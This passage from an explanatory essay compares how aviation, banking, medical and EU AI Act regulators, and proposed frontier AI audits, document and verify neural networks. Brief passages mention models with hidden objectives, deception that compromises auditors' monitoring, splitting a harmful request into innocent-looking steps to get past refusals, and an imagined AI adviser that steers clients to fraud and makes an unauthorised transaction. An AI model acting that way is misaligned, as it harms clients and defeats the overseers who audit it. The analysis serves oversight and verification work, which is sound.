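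- what the network does inside its operational domain, and outside it
- the expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in the network's outputs
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

This comes closer to what Parnas wants than a training record does, because domain, error and sensitivity are properties of the function itself. For the sine network, a proven limit on sensitivity made it possible to calculate an error bound for the entire range from a thousand test results. But the FAA defines expected error statistically, so a developer can also supply measurements that don't establish the worst-case error.

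The FAA has already agreed on suitable evidence for one small network, which Collins Aerospace built to recommend cruising altitudes. It is a level D system, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. It replaces an algorithm that needed more computing, so engineers had an existing calculation to compare it with, as they did for the ACAS Xu networks. No such calculation exists for a runway detector, so its developers must rely on people to label the images.

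Most of the new rules are still drafts. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

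The industry standard is late. In August 2025, the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on what evidence would be enough for levels A and B.

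### Conceptual soundness in banks

Banks have long used models to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on checking these models. Banks had to judge whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened.

A model is conceptually sound if its design makes sense for its purpose. Under the guidance, people independent of the model's developers examined its theory, assumptions and data, and varied the inputs to see whether the outputs responded sensibly. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and its limits.

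A strict reading of that last requirement would exclude a large neural network. A reviewer can see at once whether a linear credit model lowers the predicted risk when someone misses payments, but with a network she has to try different inputs and may miss the cases where this happens.

But the guidance also allowed for black boxes. Banks often buy models from companies that keep the code secret, and the regulators accepted that these banks might have to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. A bank that does this judges the model's concept largely by testing how the model behaves.

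Customers need a different kind of evidence. Under US law, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant the specific main reasons. The lender may take them from an attribution method such as SHAP, but as Anna's loan showed, a list of important inputs may not tell the applicant which change would get her accepted.

### Medical devices and planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. A maker has to provide evidence of the device's performance for a stated use, but doesn't have to show that anyone can follow the calculation.

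In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Before the trial, its developers set targets of detecting at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clearing at least 82.5% of the others. Among 819 patients whose results could be analysed, it detected 87.2% and correctly cleared 90.7%. The FDA authorised it for use with one model of camera, in adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease.

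This resembles Berry's proposal to specify AI with measurable targets and a defined context of use. The trial couldn't show whether the device works on pictures from other cameras, since nobody had tested it on them, and limiting the device to one camera avoids that problem.

A maker that retrains its network normally needs new authorisation for any significant change. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan sets out the intended changes, the data and tests for each one, and the benefits and risks. For example, a maker might plan to retrain its network to work with a second camera. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without another application.

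The FDA then accepts a network before it exists, based on the test it will have to pass. This works only if the test stays independent, and it stops being independent if the maker keeps trying new versions on the same patients' images.

### Technical documentation and the EU AI Act

Outside regulated products, the usual document is a model card, a short description published with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2018. A card describes the model's intended use, data, known limitations and test results for different groups of people. Large AI companies publish much longer versions called system cards. If someone has measured a face classifier's errors by age, a buyer can learn from its card that it makes more mistakes with older people.

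The EU's AI Act requires providers to document high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. Providers must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, the origin of the training data, the tests and their results, and the system's foreseeable risks.

Other articles deal with people who use the system or are affected by it:

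- Article 13 requires enough transparency for an organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires human overseers to be able to interpret the output correctly.
- Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires anyone to be able to derive how a model will behave on untested inputs. A provider can describe a network's general logic without knowing what it has learned, and an employer can explain that a low score led to a rejection without knowing how the network calculated the score. Seth and Sankarapu object that Article 14 sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. They think a saliency map would satisfy the wording, although some of these maps hardly change when researchers replace many of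 the network's weights with random numbers.

The first of these duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act gave providers until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

### How far an auditor can see into an AI company

Readers of a system card usually have to take the company's word for what it contains. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors check the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They describe four levels of audit:

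| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Earliest readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions of a system and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | Now |
| 2 | Partial access to the system's internals, company records and staff interviews, for months | Problems outside the areas sampled, sophisticated fraud | 2026 |
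| 3 | All weights and training data, with monitoring over several years | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for all companies near the frontier and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In their dates for levels 3 and 4, they assume large investments in auditing technology.

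A higher level means that the auditor can be more confident in the conclusion, which could be that the safeguards are poor, and has to trust the company less. Auditors don't get all the weights until level 3, and even then they are limited by the state of interpretability research. They may be able to prove that the company tested the model it says it tested, but not be able to derive how that model will behave.

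Much of Brundage and colleagues' proposal concerns audits whose conclusions hold for one part of a company but not for the whole. The public version of a model may be well controlled while employees use a riskier one with more permissions. A company can also connect a new tool or relax a filter without changing the model's weights. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still contribute to the same harm when another program splits the work into innocent-looking steps. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to expire automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

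Investigators' access to a system also affects what they can learn after an accident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI financial adviser that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The advisory firm has logs and prompts and can replay parts of what happened. The model's provider can check whether someone planted bad examples in the training data. An outside regulator may have only the inputs and outputs, and may be unable to reproduce the failure if the provider has quietly updated the model.

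### Evidence that something is absent

Seth and Sankarapu think governments have begun to require assurances that tests can't support. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but they can't show by testing its behaviour that it has no hidden objective. Srivastava's and Santos-Grueiro's theorems are about the same problem.

Researchers examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and compared the access that the required evidence seems to assume with the access that outside evaluators usually get. In each of the seven cases they discuss most closely, evaluators lacked the access needed for at least one claim. The comparison relies partly on judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text.

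Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. Suppose a company claims that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would supply three results:

- A probe can tell from the model's internal activity when a request is of this kind, scoring at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.
- Disabling certain components makes the model refuse much less often.
- The probe's signal or these components emerged during safety training.

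An outside verifier would repeat the work on secure computers and publish the outcome even if the claim failed.

Seth and Sankarapu address the objection that better behavioural tests and safety cases are enough, as in the regulation of aircraft and medical devices. They agree for narrow claims, but reply that people have a better understanding of how these products fail than of how learned models do, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate. EASA's caution about learned components suggests that even aviation loses some of this advantage when a component is a neural network.

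Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that probes and component tests may be as unreliable as behavioural tests while looking more scientific. They hope that three independent kinds of evidence will make up for one another's weaknesses. If a trial shows otherwise, they think governments should ask companies to prove less.

Another problem with their proposed trial is that it accepts only claims a verifier can check on a set of examples, such as that the model refuses a certain kind of request. A verifier can't check that way whether a model has a hidden objective. Behavioural tests are inadequate for the same reason, so a successful trial would leave that question open.

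### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. For a language model, the main claim might be that its release won't help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. One argument is that the model lacks the ability, supported by tests in which experts tried hard to bring it out. Another is that filters and monitors would stop an attack even if the model had the ability and did not refuse to help.

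This makes a gap in the argument easier to find. If a claim about all future users depends on 2,000 test conversations, the writer has to say why those conversations are representative, and a reviewer can disagree. The argument can still be wrong, as Strigini's complaint about mistaken safety analyses shows.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs continue. Waiting until release can be too late, because a model that uses tools during training could damage other people's systems before then. But the model will keep changing as it trains, so the writer of such a case has to argue from test results for an earlier version. A sensible case would therefore depend more on containment, such as which networks the model can reach and who can stop the run. Engineers can specify access controls precisely, even if they can't do the same for the model.

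### The function and its domain

Parnas wants a program's makers to document what it computes and which situations it can handle. Regulators have made more progress on documenting the situations. For example, IDx-DR is specified for a particular camera and group of patients, and developers of aviation systems must state an operational domain.

However, people describe these domains in terms of the world, and the network receives only numbers. "Daylight without heavy rain" may be clear to a pilot, but a computer can't determine from that description whether a particular image, with low sun and a wet runway, belongs to the domain. One line of code can reject inputs above π/2 before they reach the sine polynomial, but a runway detector would need a separate monitor to recognise unfamiliar images, and that monitor might well be another learned function.

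Regulators accept records of the process, the data and the tests as evidence for the function itself. They partly make up for the lack of a description of the function by restricting what the system may do, so the cruising-altitude network only advises a pilot and IDx-DR only looks for one disease. In his 2025 keynote, Parnas proposed going further and holding all critical software to the same required properties.

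General-purpose language models have neither the description nor such narrow limits. Their makers publish rules about what users may not do, but these rules don't identify which permitted questions the model will answer correctly. An auditor with complete access to the company could confirm every test result in the system card and still be unable to list those questions.
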